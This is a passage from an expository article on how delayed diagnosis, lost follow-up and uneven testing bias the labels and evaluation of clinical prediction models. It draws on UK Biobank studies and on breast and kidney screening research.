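With the random groups, sensitivity stayed at about 0.91 throughout when the validation labels were correct. When they were biased, it fell to 0.826, 0.828 and 0.826 in the three groups, although only the first group had any wrong labels. The model would have looked fair in a comparison of the three groups, but it was missing about one dense image in six, up from one in twelve.

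## When diagnoses are recorded late or follow-up is lost

Doctors eventually diagnose many of the ill people they miss at first. Models that predict disease usually learn from a label with a time limit, such as "diagnosed with diabetes within five years". The label therefore depends on when a diagnosis enters the record and whether the patient is still in the database by then.

### A code's date and a disease's date

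A diagnosis code carries the date a clinician entered it, but the disease may have begun years before. Researchers can measure part of this gap for diabetes in UK Biobank, a cohort of about 500,000 British volunteers, mostly aged 40 to 70 when they enrolled between 2006 and 2010. The project measured participants' HbA1c, the share of hemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. It did not send the results to participants or their doctors.

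Young, McGovern and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of population-level HbA1c screening on reducing diabetes diagnostic delay*, identified 1,703 people whose HbA1c was in the diabetes range (48 mmol/mol or more) but whose records held no sign of diabetes. These people waited a median of 2.2 years for a clinical diagnosis, and their typical HbA1c rose from 51.3 to 58.2 in the meantime. The full delay was longer, because their blood sugar had crossed the threshold at some unknown time before enrollment. Women and people without obesity tended to wait longer. The researchers found no clear link between the wait and ethnicity or deprivation.

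Delayed diagnosis changes what a five-year label means. Suppose 20 people develop a disease each year in each of two towns, and diagnosis takes one year in the first town and three in the second. Over any five years, doctors in each town record 100 new diagnoses, so the recorded rates match. But 20 of those 100 people were already ill at the start of the period in the first town, compared with 60 in the second. Another 20 people in the first town and 60 in the second fall ill during the period but are labeled healthy because they haven't yet been diagnosed. A model trained on the second town's records mostly learns to identify people who are already ill and about to be diagnosed, even though its predicted rates match the recorded rates perfectly.

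Real labels contain a less extreme mixture of new and late-recorded disease. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, studied UK Biobank participants who had no record of diabetes at enrollment. Among those whose first record came within a year, 48% had already had an HbA1c in the diabetes range at enrollment, and another 26% had been just below it. Among those first recorded two to five years after enrollment, 13% had already been in the range. Their counts imply that about 23% of all first diabetes records over the five years belonged to people who were already in the range at enrollment. A one-year label therefore contains a much larger share of late-recorded cases than a five-year one.

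The same thing happens over a few hours in hospitals. Jeong and colleagues cite a sepsis model that performed much worse when researchers scored only the predictions it made before treatment began, so part of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who had already recognized the sepsis.

Late diagnosis codes can also reverse the apparent order of events. Kim and colleagues warn that if a doctor documents cognitive impairment after a patient has started a treatment, the impairment can look like a consequence of the treatment even though it came first. They report that recognition tends to come later for racial and ethnic minorities and for poorer people. Some diseases will have progressed by then, which changes the mix of stages in the data.

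### Patients who leave the database

Some patients move, change insurers or stop attending before the period ends. If they had no diagnosis by their last visit, statisticians call their outcomes censored, because what happened afterwards is unknown. (Disparate censorship is a different problem, caused by missing tests.) In *An empirical analysis of dealing with patients who are lost to follow-up*, Reps, Rijnbeek and colleagues (2021) found that 60.5% of a sample of 86,360 US patients taking medication for depression had less than three years of follow-up.

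When patients leave follow-up after a diagnosis, developers already know their label. When patients leave without one, developers often count them as healthy, drop everyone who left, or drop only those who left undiagnosed. The last option looks attractive because it keeps every known case and every remaining label is correct.

The third option did worst in a simulation by Reps and colleagues. They filled in the missing outcomes so that every patient had a known result after three years, then cut short the follow-up of the patients with the most other illnesses. When half the patients left early, a model trained with the third option reached an AUC of 0.837 on its own training data but only 0.607 on patients with complete follow-up, where models trained with the other two options reached 0.68. The third option keeps very ill patients who left early only if they had the outcome, so the model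 learns that serious illness nearly guarantees it. Its predicted risks were also far too high.

Counting patients who left the data as healthy made the predicted risks slightly too low. Reps and colleagues still prefer this to excluding everyone who left, because some outcomes remove patients from the data. For example, a model of sudden cardiac death would lose most of its cases if it excluded patients who died. The simulation was deliberately extreme. In real records, the choice made little difference for most one-year predictions but mattered more over three years.

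### Letting those who stayed stand in for those who left

An example shows how far off the simple options can be and how statisticians correct them. Suppose a clinic wants to follow 1,000 patients for two years. Its doctors diagnose 100 of them in the first year, and at the end of that year half of the other 900 move away. If everyone had stayed, the doctors would have found another 90 cases in the second year, so the true two-year risk is 19%.

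If the people who moved are a random half, the clinic finds 45 of those 90 cases. Counting the movers as healthy gives 145 cases in 1,000, or 14.5%. Dropping them gives 145 cases in 550, or 26.4%, because this keeps all the early cases but only half of everyone else. *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* gives the general reason: people whose disease would appear late have more time to leave before it does, so early cases are overrepresented among the patients who remain.

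Inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting lets the patients who stayed represent similar patients who left. Piller, Orsini and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction techniques for survival analysis*, describe it as three steps:

1. Estimate the chance *G* that a patient is still under observation at each point in time.
2. Give each patient a weight of 1/*G*, taking *G* at the date of diagnosis or at the end of the period, whichever comes first. Anyone who left earlier without a diagnosis gets a weight of zero.
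3. Train an ordinary classifier on the weighted patients.

In the clinic, the 100 early cases each get a weight of 1, because nobody had left when doctors diagnosed them. The 450 people who stayed, including 45 cases, each get a weight of 1/0.5, or 2. The weighted number of cases is 100 + 45 × 2 = 190 in 1,000, which matches the true rate of 19%.

Patients rarely leave at random, though. Suppose 400 of the 900 undiagnosed patients have unstable insurance and 350 of them leave, while 100 of the 500 with stable insurance leave. Of the 90 later cases, 80 are in the unstable group. If these patients leave at the same rate as the rest of their group, the clinic finds only 18 of the 90 cases, and giving everyone who stayed a weight of 2 produces an estimated risk of 13.6%. If the records include insurance, an analyst can estimate the chance of staying separately for each group. The weights are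 then 8 for the unstable group, where one in eight stayed, and 1.25 for the stable group, which brings the estimate back to 19%.

The method fails when patients' chances of leaving depend on illness that isn't in their records. If the sicker members of the unstable group were the most likely to leave, the clinic might find 5 of the group's cases instead of 10. The weighted estimate would then be 15%, and the clinic couldn't detect the error from its own data.

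| Estimated risk (true risk 19%) | Leaving is random | Leaving depends on insurance | Leaving also depends on unrecorded illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count leavers as healthy | 14.5% | 11.8% | 11.3% |
| Drop undiagnosed leavers | 26.4% | 21.5% | 20.5% |
| Same weight for everyone who stayed | 19.0% | 13.6% | 12.6% |
| Separate weights by insurance | 19.0% | 19.0% | 15.0% |

In the last column, dropping the leavers comes closest to the truth, but only because two errors partly cancel.

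Sicker patients do drop out. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* gives an example from HIV treatment programs, which count patients' CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. In programs that did not actively follow up their patients, those who disappeared had a median count of 64 on entry, compared with 123 for those who stayed. In programs with active follow-up, the medians were 115 and 123. An analyst could use the CD4 count on entry to calculate the weights, but not a decline that began after a patient's last visit.

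*Robust Decision Curve Analysis for Survival Risk Prediction Models* (Farahmand, Lopez-Mendez and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions for using weights based on patients' characteristics to correct for lost follow-up. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, leaving follow-up must be unrelated to the outcome. Every kind of patient must have some real chance of staying in follow-up, and the model that estimates that chance must be correct.

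Net benefit scores a model by the ill patients it correctly selects for treatment, minus a penalty for the healthy ones it selects needlessly. In simulations where high-risk patients left follow-up sooner, the standard estimate of net benefit was up to 58% too low. Weighting the remaining patients to represent those who had left kept the error within 4% when the model used to calculate the weights was correct. The weights were least reliable when only very high-risk patients qualified for treatment, because few such patients remained and each had to represent many others.

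The same difficulty affects evaluation when no one records why patients left. According to *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers score such models, no widely accepted measure stays unbiased when leaving is linked to the outcome, yet some studies claim the best performance on real data of this kind. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) proposes a score that models the time of illness and the time of leaving together. This requires an assumption about how the two are related, because the data never show both times for the same person.

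Even ideal weights correct only for people who leave follow-up. If a woman stays registered for five years and nobody tests her, her follow-up counts as complete, so the method treats her "healthy" label as correct and gives it one of the largest weights.

### What UK Biobank's records missed

Jeong and colleagues could check such labels against blood results. They studied 186,449 participants who had been registered with a general practitioner (GP) for at least a year before enrollment. Besides HbA1c, they used enrollment tests of kidney function and hemoglobin. Participants were in the range for chronic kidney disease if two blood markers both indicated poor filtering by the kidneys, and in the range for anemia if hemoglobin was below 12 g/dL in women or 13 g/dL in men.

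A condition counted as recorded if the participant reported it at enrollment or if earlier records contained a diagnosis. For diabetes and anemia, an earlier relevant prescription also counted. A condition counted as recognized when the first diagnosis code or relevant prescription appeared after enrollment.

| | Diabetes range | Kidney disease range | Anemia range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with such a value | 6,663 | 1,967 | 7,600 |
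| Share with no record at enrollment | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Of those without a record, share recognized within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Share recognized within a year of a first abnormal GP result | 81% | 37% | 38% |

Lack of testing explains little of the delay in recording kidney disease and anemia. Among participants without a recorded diagnosis, GPs in England and Wales retested 97% of those with results in the kidney disease range and 85% of those in the anemia range. Among those who never received a diagnostic code, 70% of the kidney group and 42% of the anemia group had an abnormal GP result on file. A developer who used laboratory values as well as codes could recover much of the diagnostic information missing for these patients.

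A missing code may not be a mistake, because one test result doesn't amount to a diagnosis and a doctor may reasonably decide that a slightly low hemoglobin needs no label. Recognition of anemia within five years rose with severity, from 23% of cases with a hemoglobin shortfall under 0.5 g/dL to 54% of those with a shortfall of 2 g/dL or more. But even after a second abnormal GP result at least 90 days later, only 24% of the anemia group received a code or prescription within the next year.

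Some abnormal values also went away. UK Biobank remeasured some participants in 2012 and 2013. Of those who still had no recorded diagnosis, 117 of 452 were still in the anemia range, 43 of 61 in the kidney range and 10 of 23 in the diabetes range. This comparison probably understates how often abnormal values persisted, because it leaves out everyone diagnosed in the meantime.

UK Biobank's volunteers are also healthier and less deprived than the British population, so the exact shares may not apply elsewhere, but the general pattern does. Jeong and colleagues cite an audit in England and Wales in which 30% of people who met the laboratory criteria for moderate or severe kidney disease had no code for it. In a study of five other countries, 62% to 96% of people with moderate disease had no recorded diagnosis.

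### Who was recognized sooner

Jeong and colleagues found that doctors recognized unrecorded anemia faster in poorer and non-white participants, the opposite of what unequal access would suggest. Within five years, doctors had recognized 36% of unrecorded cases in the most deprived fifth of participants and 25% in the least deprived fifth. The figures were 44% for non-white participants and 30% for white participants. Recognition rates were also higher among older people and those who had a hemoglobin test in the year before enrollment.

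The same groups were more likely to have a recorded diagnosis already at enrollment. Among participants in the anemia range, 57% of non-white people had one, compared with 36% of white people, and 45% of the most deprived had one, compared with 34% of the least deprived.

Severity doesn't explain this, since the typical shortfall in hemoglobin was 0.4 g/dL in each of these groups. Inherited blood disorders such as sickle-cell disease are recorded under anemia codes and are more common in non-white participants, but removing those codes only reduced the ethnic difference in later recognition from 14 to 11 percentage points. Poorer patients may see doctors more often for other illnesses, but the differences remained after the researchers adjusted for testing in the previous year. The researchers say they can't determine the cause from their data, or whether anemia was recognized earlier in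 its course in these groups.

The patterns were weaker for kidney disease and diabetes. For kidney disease, only prior testing made a clear difference. The disease was recognized in 60% of those tested in the previous year and 48% of the rest. For diabetes, no simple comparison between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though adjusted models suggested faster recognition in deprived participants and slower recognition in non-white ones. The ethnic difference faded once the models included severity.

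The direction of the bias therefore depends on the disease and the health system. If an anemia model were trained on these codes, its labels would understate the disease more in white and well-off participants. A correction that assumed deprived groups always go undiagnosed more often would make these labels less accurate.

### What the recorded label cost

Jeong and colleagues next asked how much the missing diagnoses matter for case finding, which means choosing which undiagnosed people to test. A model trained to predict recorded diagnoses is poorly suited to this. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 people each include 10 with the disease, and doctors have recorded 9 of the cases in the first group and 5 in the second. A perfect model of the recorded label would give the first group the higher score, 9% against 5%. But among people without a recorded diagnosis, only 1 in 91 of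 the first group has the disease, compared with 5 in 95 of the second.

The researchers trained models on the same demographics, health care use and codes from the year before enrollment. They changed only the label and, for some labels, which participants they trained on. The main models used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. The researchers then ranked participants who had no record and were not used in training, and counted how many abnormal values they would find by testing the top 10%.

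| Training label | Diabetes range, found per 1,000 tested | Kidney range | Anemia range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random testing) | about 8 | about 4 | about 30 |
| Recorded before enrollment | 15.2 | 13.2 | 64.7 |
| Recorded or abnormal at enrollment | 18.9 | 14.3 | 76.3 |
| Recognized within five years | 20.8 | 15.5 | 67.7 |
| Measured at enrollment | 20.5 | 17.1 | 91.6 |

The recorded label included 26% fewer people in the diabetes range than the measured label, 23% fewer in the kidney range and 29% fewer in the anemia range. The gap was larger for more serious abnormalities, reaching 48% for hemoglobin below 11 g/dL, so unrecorded borderline results alone are unlikely to explain it.

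The comparison is imperfect because the measured-label models trained only on people without a record, while the recorded-label models trained on everyone. The second label in the table avoids this problem, since it uses the same people as the recorded label and adds the abnormal values. Models trained on the recorded label still found 8% to 20% fewer cases than models trained on this second label.

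Logistic regression, a simpler method, gave similar gaps for diabetes and anemia but none for kidney disease. Measured labels are better but scarce, and for kidney disease the model trained on them had only about 500 positive examples to learn from, with 512 columns of sparse code history among its inputs. Without those columns, the model trained on recorded labels found 17% fewer cases than the one trained on measured labels.

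The labels also changed who would be tested. For diabetes, the model trained on measured labels selected 74% of non-white participants without a recorded diagnosis and found 89% of the cases in that group. The model trained on recorded labels selected 26% and found 32%. With each model, about 3% of the non-white participants selected had diabetes-range values. The share of cases found among white participants hardly changed, so the whole improvement came from non-white participants.

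*Ethnic differences in prevalence of actionable HbA1c levels in UK Biobank* supports the heavier testing. It estimates that 3.6% of South Asian participants and 3.0% of Black participants had undiagnosed diabetes, compared with 0.8% overall. Some of the extra cases may not be diabetes, because HbA1c can read higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar. Labels based on measured HbA1c are therefore biased too, although they depend much less on access to care than recorded diagnoses do.

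For anemia, using the measured label instead of the recorded one helped people under 55 most, raising the share of their cases found from 25% to 43%. It also nearly doubled the share found among men, from 12% to 23%. But in the small group under 55 with kidney-range values, using the measured label found 4% of cases, compared with 12% for the recorded label, because it concentrated testing on older people.

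### When later diagnoses pick the wrong model

Hospitals rarely have blood results from everyone, so developers usually judge a model by whether it predicts later diagnoses. Jeong and colleagues tested whether this method picks the right model for case finding. They used censoring weights mainly because the GP records stop in 2016 or 2017. These end dates have little to do with anyone's health, so the weights' main assumption is fairly safe.

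For anemia, the boosting model trained on five-year recognition was the best of the four at predicting later diagnoses (AUC 0.70) and the worst at detecting low hemoglobin at enrollment (0.63). The measured-label model showed the reverse pattern, with an AUC of 0.63 for later diagnoses and 0.71 for low hemoglobin. A developer with only the records would have chosen the model that was worst at detecting low hemoglobin.

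Kidney disease showed a smaller reversal between the same two models. For diabetes, which doctors recognize quickly, the two models detected high HbA1c at enrollment about equally well.

Later diagnoses include new disease, so they aren't simply a bad measure. By the study's counts, about 85% of people whose first anemia record came within five years had normal hemoglobin at enrollment. The model that performed best on later diagnoses may be good at predicting who will become anemic, which would be useful for prevention, but it is the wrong model for finding people who are anemic now.

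The researchers also tried to correct the models trained on recorded labels. They estimated how likely a case with given characteristics was to be recorded, then used that estimate to convert each person's predicted chance of a record into a chance of unrecorded disease, as in the two groups of 100. Positive-unlabeled learning uses corrections of this kind. With logistic regression, the correction raised the number of anemia cases found per 1,000 tests from 56.8 to 74.1, about the same as the 73.3 from training directly on the blood results. With boosting, it closed only part of the gap for anemia and almost none of it for diabetes.

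Estimating those chances requires blood results that don't depend on a doctor's order, and anyone who has such results can train on them directly. When the researchers used such results for a random 10% of training participants, direct training did as well as the correction on diabetes and kidney disease and better on anemia.

### Long histories of diagnosis codes

A model trained on more data and longer patient histories can learn the record's gaps in more detail. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on data from 402,799 UK Biobank participants. It works like the language models behind chatbots, but its input is a person's diagnoses in order of age, and it predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. Its average AUC for the next diagnosis was about 0.76, and its predicted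 rates closely matched the recorded ones.

UK Biobank collects diagnoses from GPs, hospitals, registries and the participants themselves, but some of these sources miss some people or periods. In the study by Jeong and colleagues, five-year recognition of diabetes was 81% among participants with continuous GP records and 52% across the whole cohort, many of whom have no such records.

Shmatko and colleagues say that Delphi-2M learned patterns that come only from how the data were collected. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates ten times higher on average in people who already had another hospital record. For septicaemia, a blood infection that hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, the predicted rate was eight times higher. Some of the difference is real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but the researchers attribute part of it to incomplete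 data.

Recruitment also distorts the UK Biobank data, which contain no deaths before enrollment because participants had to be alive to enroll. A model can wrongly link the sudden appearance of deaths after enrollment to whatever staff recorded about participants on the day they enrolled.

Delphi-2M's average AUC was 0.67 on the records of 1.93 million Danes, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank, so many of its patterns hold in another country. The Danish result doesn't rule out the collection effects, because the diagnoses came from hospital registers, where a tendency to predict hospital diagnoses for people who already have some would probably raise the score too. For diabetes, a single HbA1c measurement predicted later diagnoses better than Delphi-2M did.

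## How late diagnosis changes the disease stages a model sees

A cancer diagnosed three years late has usually grown and may have spread. Doctors grade many diseases by stage. For most cancers, stage 1 means a small tumor in one place and stage 4 means the cancer has reached distant organs. A group's stage distribution is the shares of its patients diagnosed at early and late stages, and it depends on both the disease and how soon people get tested.

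Diagnosed cases can be heavily skewed toward later stages. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, followed 123,460 UK Biobank participants who had no diagnosis of chronic kidney disease at enrollment. Within five years doctors diagnosed 3,524 of them, about three-quarters at stage 3 and a fifth at stages 1 or 2. Early kidney disease causes no symptoms, and finding it usually takes a urine test that most people never have.

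### Lead time, length bias and overdiagnosis

Lead time is how much earlier a test finds a disease than symptoms would have. Suppose a woman has a tumor that will cause symptoms when she is 64 and kill her at 67, whatever her doctors do. She survives for three years after diagnosis if symptoms reveal the tumor, but for six if a screening scan finds it when she is 61. A model that predicts five-year survival after diagnosis would get the label "died" in the first case and "survived" in the second, although she dies at 67 in both. Trained on many such records, it would wrongly learn that people from well-screened groups have milder cancers.

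Screening also finds some kinds of tumor more easily than others. Suppose 100 slow-growing and 100 fast-growing tumors arise in a population each year, and a perfect scan could detect the slow ones for six years before they cause symptoms but the fast ones for only one year. On any given day, 600 slow tumors and 100 fast ones would be detectable. Scanning everyone once would therefore produce a set of cancers that is 86% slow-growing, even though the two kinds arise equally often. This effect, called length-biased sampling, occurs because a test is more likely to find a disease that stays detectable without symptoms for longer. If everyone had a scan every three years, the scans would find all the slow tumors but only a third of the fast ones, and the rest would cause symptoms between scans.

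Some tumors grow too slowly to ever cause symptoms or death, and finding one is called overdiagnosis. Suppose 40 such tumors also arise each year, so that a population with regular scans has 240 diagnoses a year and an identical population without scans has 200. If scans find cancers early and symptoms reveal them late, 72% of the screened population's diagnoses are early, compared with 67% if the harmless tumors are excluded. Overdiagnosis therefore improves a group's stage distribution without helping anyone in it.

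Overdiagnosis inflates the recorded rate of disease in the well-served group, at least if the goal is to predict disease that needs treatment. A model trained on both populations would assign a 20% higher cancer risk to people who resemble the screened population. Better labeling can't easily fix this, because a biopsy usually can't show which early cancers would have stayed harmless.

### Stage at diagnosis in England

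England's cancer registry records the stage of most cancers along with the patient's ethnicity and home address, so researchers can compare stage between groups across the whole country. The differences between groups vary with the type of cancer, so *Understanding Ethnic Inequalities in Cancer Diagnosis in UK Primary Care* has to compare each cancer separately.

*Anogenital HPV-Related Cancers in Women* examined cancers linked to human papillomavirus (HPV) and found that only White ethnicity was significantly associated with stage 1 disease, for both cervical and vulval cancer. Stage 4 disease was associated with Asian ethnicity for cervical cancer and with Black or mixed ethnicity for vulval cancer. After adjustment for age and deprivation, Black women were still more likely than White women to have late-stage vulval cancer, but the ethnic difference in cervical cancer did not persist,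 which suggests that deprivation may matter more for that cancer.

*Women with HPV-Driven Anal and Genital Disease*, a study of an English cohort, found no significant link between ethnicity and the stage of anogenital cancer, possibly because the numbers were small. For anal cancer, the estimated odds of late rather than early diagnosis were 9.6 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, but the confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 126, so the data are compatible with anything from slightly lower to much higher odds. However, Black women had 92% lower odds than White women of being diagnosed through an urgent referral for suspected cancer rather than as an emergency.

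Adjusted figures like these can understate the difference a model learns from, because it trains on unadjusted records. *Understanding Ethnic Inequalities in Cancer Diagnosis in UK Primary Care* collects odds of late diagnosis from English cohorts, adjusted for deprivation and, for liver cancer, also for route to diagnosis. These adjustments help researchers isolate the role of ethnicity, but they also remove some of the effect of unequal access.

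Deprivation is also hard to measure. *Intersectional inequalities in advanced stage diagnosis of colorectal cancer in England* uses the deprivation score of the patient's neighborhood, which typically has 1,000 to 3,000 people, so a poor patient in a well-off area counts as well off.

### Why the group diagnosed late can look better served

Suppose a cancer-imaging model detects 60% of early cancers and 90% of late ones in every patient group. In a well-screened group, half the recorded cancers are early, so the model's sensitivity is 75%. In a group with worse access to care, where doctors diagnose cancer later, 30% of recorded cancers are early, so the model's sensitivity is 81% and it appears to work better.

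The advantage disappears when a hospital uses the model for screening, because most of the cancers to be detected are then early. If 80% are early, its sensitivity is 66% in both groups. The recorded mix of stages can also hide a real weakness. Suppose the model was trained on few early cancers from the late-diagnosed group and detects only 50% of that group's early cancers. Its measured sensitivity for the group is still 78%, above the well-screened group's 75%, but in screening it would fall to 58%.

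| | Early cancers detected | Late cancers detected | Early share in the records | Measured sensitivity | Sensitivity in screening (80% early) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-screened group | 60% | 90% | 50% | 75% | 66% |
| Late-diagnosed group, same accuracy at each stage | 60% | 90% | 30% | 81% | 66% |
| Late-diagnosed group, lower accuracy on early cancers | 50% | 90% | 30% | 78% | 58% |

A developer who tried to equalize the measured sensitivities would lower the cutoff for the well-screened group, which would widen the gap in screening. Comparing sensitivity within each stage avoids this mistake, but the developer needs to know each cancer's stage and have enough early cases from every group.

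Real models show differences of this size. *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues, 2025) tested a breast-screening product from Lunit on 163,449 exams from Emory's hospitals in Atlanta. Lunit partly funded the study. The model detected 754 of 914 invasive cancers (82%) and 248 of 454 non-invasive ones (55%). Non-invasive cancers have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some would never do so. Overall, the model detected 73% of cancers. If 90% of the cancers had been invasive, it would have detected 80% with the same accuracy on each type.

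Brown-Mulry and colleagues judged the model's performance to be similar across racial groups, although its sensitivity was 77% for White women and 71% for Black women. For differences in cancer type alone to explain this gap, the share of non-invasive cancers would have to be more than 20 points higher among Black women. Late diagnosis would instead lower that share. If it was lower among Black women in this population, the sensitivity gap within each cancer type would be larger than the overall figures suggest.

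The choice of which cancers to count matters even more. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 women from five British screening services. The UK invites women for screening every three years, and the study followed its participants for 39 months. It counted 876 cancers found at the original screening, 336 that appeared between screens (interval cancers) and 789 found at the next screen.

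The system's sensitivity was 91% on the 876 screen-detected cancers alone but 54% on all 2,001 cancers, because it flagged only about a quarter of the interval and next-round cancers. Its specificity was 94% either way. The first human reader's sensitivity on all the cancers was 44%. If the women with next-round cancers had never returned for another screen, and symptoms had not revealed those cancers within 39 months, the system's sensitivity would have appeared to be 73%. A model can therefore look more accurate when a group stops attending screening.

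Kelly and colleagues also provide some evidence on overdiagnosis, from a simulation in which the system replaced the second of two human readers. This arrangement found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed. Of these, 215 were high-risk, so most were not the kind that doctors worry about overtreating. But the study could not count every case of overdiagnosis, because a slow-growing cancer flagged by the system counted as a false alarm if nobody diagnosed it within 39 months.

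In CT scans, tumor size is a rough substitute for stage. *BenchX* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that detect pancreatic tumors on 85,355 abdominal scans. The models did worst on small tumors and on tumors in the tail of the pancreas. They also did worse in young patients and in some racial minorities. The main measure, F1, combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. It fell as low as 2.5% for one minority group in scans from Stanford.

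F1 depends on how common tumors are in each group, so it is a poor measure for this comparison. A model with 75% sensitivity and 90% specificity has an F1 of 81% if half the patients have tumors and 23% if one in fifty does. A fairer comparison would measure sensitivity separately for small and large tumors in each racial group. Race was unknown for about two-thirds of the scans, which further reduces the number of scans in groups that are already small.

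Models do worse on small tumors partly because these are harder to see, but a shortage of training examples also seems to contribute. *FreeTumor* (2025) describes a method that adds artificial tumors to CT scans for training. Across four types of tumor and the lung lesions of COVID-19, average sensitivity for tumors and lesions under 2 cm rose from 49.7% to 66.1% with this method.

Public datasets often contain mostly late disease. *Radiomic Feature Selection Using Gradient Loss of Deep Neural Network* (2026) uses a lung cancer collection with 134 scans of stage 1 or 2 cancers and 288 of stage 3, close to the mix in the late-diagnosed group above. The study balanced the classes by oversampling, which gives the early cases more weight but doesn't add early cancers from people who were never scanned.

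A dataset has spectrum bias when its range of disease differs from the range a model will meet in practice. The review *State of abdominal CT datasets* rated 52% of the larger datasets it assessed as having spectrum bias, but only about 5% as having labeling bias. Correct labels therefore don't guarantee a suitable mix of stages. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* warns that vendors' datasets may contain too many images with obvious disease, which inflates reported accuracy.

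### Estimating hidden kidney disease

If doctors find one group's disease at later stages, they probably missed some of that group's early disease. Cancer researchers already use this reasoning to detect delays in diagnosis. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues use it with a hidden Markov model to correct training labels. Such a model describes an unobserved process that moves step by step between several states. The next state depends only on the current one, and each state produces visible signals with certain probabilities.

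Here the hidden states are no disease, early disease and late disease. In each period a healthy person may develop early disease, and a person with early disease may progress to late disease, but nobody recovers. The observed data are the test records for each period, which show a negative result, early disease, late disease or no test. A person's chance of being tested depends on their stage and group. A positive test counts as a diagnosis and ends the person's follow-up.

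The researchers first tried the method on simulated patients, whose true disease they knew. Each simulation had 50,000 people over ten periods, with a fifth of them in the undertested group. These were the chances of a test in each period:

| True stage | Reference group | Undertested group |
|---|---|---|
| No disease | 2.5% | 1% |
| Early disease | 10% | 5% |
| Late disease | 30% | 30% |

In both groups, a person with early disease had a 10% chance of progressing in each period. If *b* is the chance of a test during early disease and *p* is the chance of progressing, then with unlimited follow-up:

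share of cases found early = b / (1 − (1 − b)(1 − p))

This gives 53% for the reference group and 34% for the undertested group, so unequal testing alone makes the undertested group's disease look more advanced.

The method aims to predict the chance that a person would receive a diagnosis if doctors tested them as often as they test people in the reference group at the same stage. Statisticians call this a counterfactual because it concerns something that didn't happen. In the earlier example, two people had the same 20% risk, but a model of recorded diagnoses predicted 18% for one and 10% for the other. The counterfactual target would be 18% for both. It removes the difference in testing but keeps any real difference in disease. It still differs from the chance that a person is ill, because it leaves out cases that doctors miss in the reference group.

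The correction has four steps:

1. Fit the hidden Markov model, which means finding the testing, disease and progression rates that make the observed test records most probable.
2. For each undiagnosed person in the undertested group, estimate the probability of each stage at each date, and from that the chance of a diagnosis at the reference group's testing rate.
3. Use that chance to draw a new label at random. Everyone who already has a diagnosis keeps it, and so does everyone in the reference group, diagnosed or not.
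4. Train an ordinary prediction model on the new labels.

The method keeps existing diagnoses fixed, so it scales down the undiagnosed people's chances to keep the total right. Suppose doctors diagnosed 40 people in the undertested group and the model estimates that reference testing would have found 60. The new labels should then add about 20 cases, so if the undiagnosed people's chances add up to 25, the method scales them down to total about 20.

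In the simulations, a model trained on the recorded labels had an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.34 in the undertested group, so it substantially underestimated risk. The correction reduced the ratio to 1.02 according to the article's abstract, or 1.01 according to its results section. The AUC was 0.70 with or without the correction, so the correction improved only calibration.

The correction assumes that tests are never wrong. When the researchers simulated a test that missed 10% of early and 5% of late cases, the ratio improved only from 1.33 to 1.20. The model estimated a 65% chance of progressing in each period, but the true chance was 10%. This is probably because the model treats every negative result as proof of health. If a test misses a patient's disease and a later test finds it at a late stage, the model can fit the record only with very fast progression.

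### Kidney disease in UK Biobank

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues then applied the method to the UK Biobank participants over ten six-month periods. They counted stages 1 and 2 as early disease and stages 3 to 5 as late. They took a normal albumin-to-creatinine ratio, a urine measure of protein leaking through the kidneys, as proof of no disease. The chance of a test depended on age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation and existing diabetes, hypertension or cardiovascular disease.

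Diabetes raised the odds of a test in any six-month period the most, by a factor of about 10, and hypertension raised them by a factor of 2.8. Women had 31% lower odds than men, non-White participants had 49% higher odds than White participants, and people in the most deprived areas had 11% higher odds than others. The researchers suggest that unrecorded illnesses may explain why doctors tested the last two groups more. Overall, people without late disease had about a 2.5% chance of a test in each six-month period, compared with 58% for people with late disease.

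The article describes the reference group as White men with diabetes, hypertension and cardiovascular disease who live outside the most deprived areas. But its equation sets the effects of those three conditions to zero, which would make the reference group people without them. The results fit the written description better, since people without diabetes gained most from the correction.

The ordinary model's observed-to-expected ratio was 1.55 for people without diabetes, 1.13 for people with diabetes, and 1.51 overall. The corrected model's ratio was 1.01 in all three cases.

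These figures are much weaker evidence than the simulations, because some of the "observed" cases were estimates. The hidden Markov model generated them, and the researchers used them to score the corrected model, which had trained on labels from the same source. A ratio of 1.51 implies about 5,300 cases, compared with 3,524 recorded diagnoses, so roughly a third of the cases in the scoring data were estimates. If the hidden Markov model had wrongly doubled the number of missed cases, the corrected model would have learned the inflated rate and still scored close to 1. The researchers corrected for overfitting by repeating the analysis on resampled data, but this does not test whether the estimated cases are real.

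The fitted model implies that early kidney disease takes about four years to become late disease, and that doctors had diagnosed 58% of cases after five years. Both figures are consistent with earlier studies, which gives the estimates some support. But a normal urine test doesn't rule out kidney disease, because some patients' kidneys filter poorly without leaking much protein. The application therefore resembles the simulation with imperfect tests, in which the correction removed less than half of the error. UK Biobank's enrollment blood tests, which the study of recorded and measured labels used, could provide a partial check.

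### Severity at the first heart-failure visit

Doctors often measure patients repeatedly after a diagnosis, and those measurements carry information that the kidney model ignores. Chiang, Shanmugam and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities*, used them to study 2,942 patients at a New York hospital whose hearts pumped too weakly. Their model gives each patient a hidden severity score that changes steadily over time:

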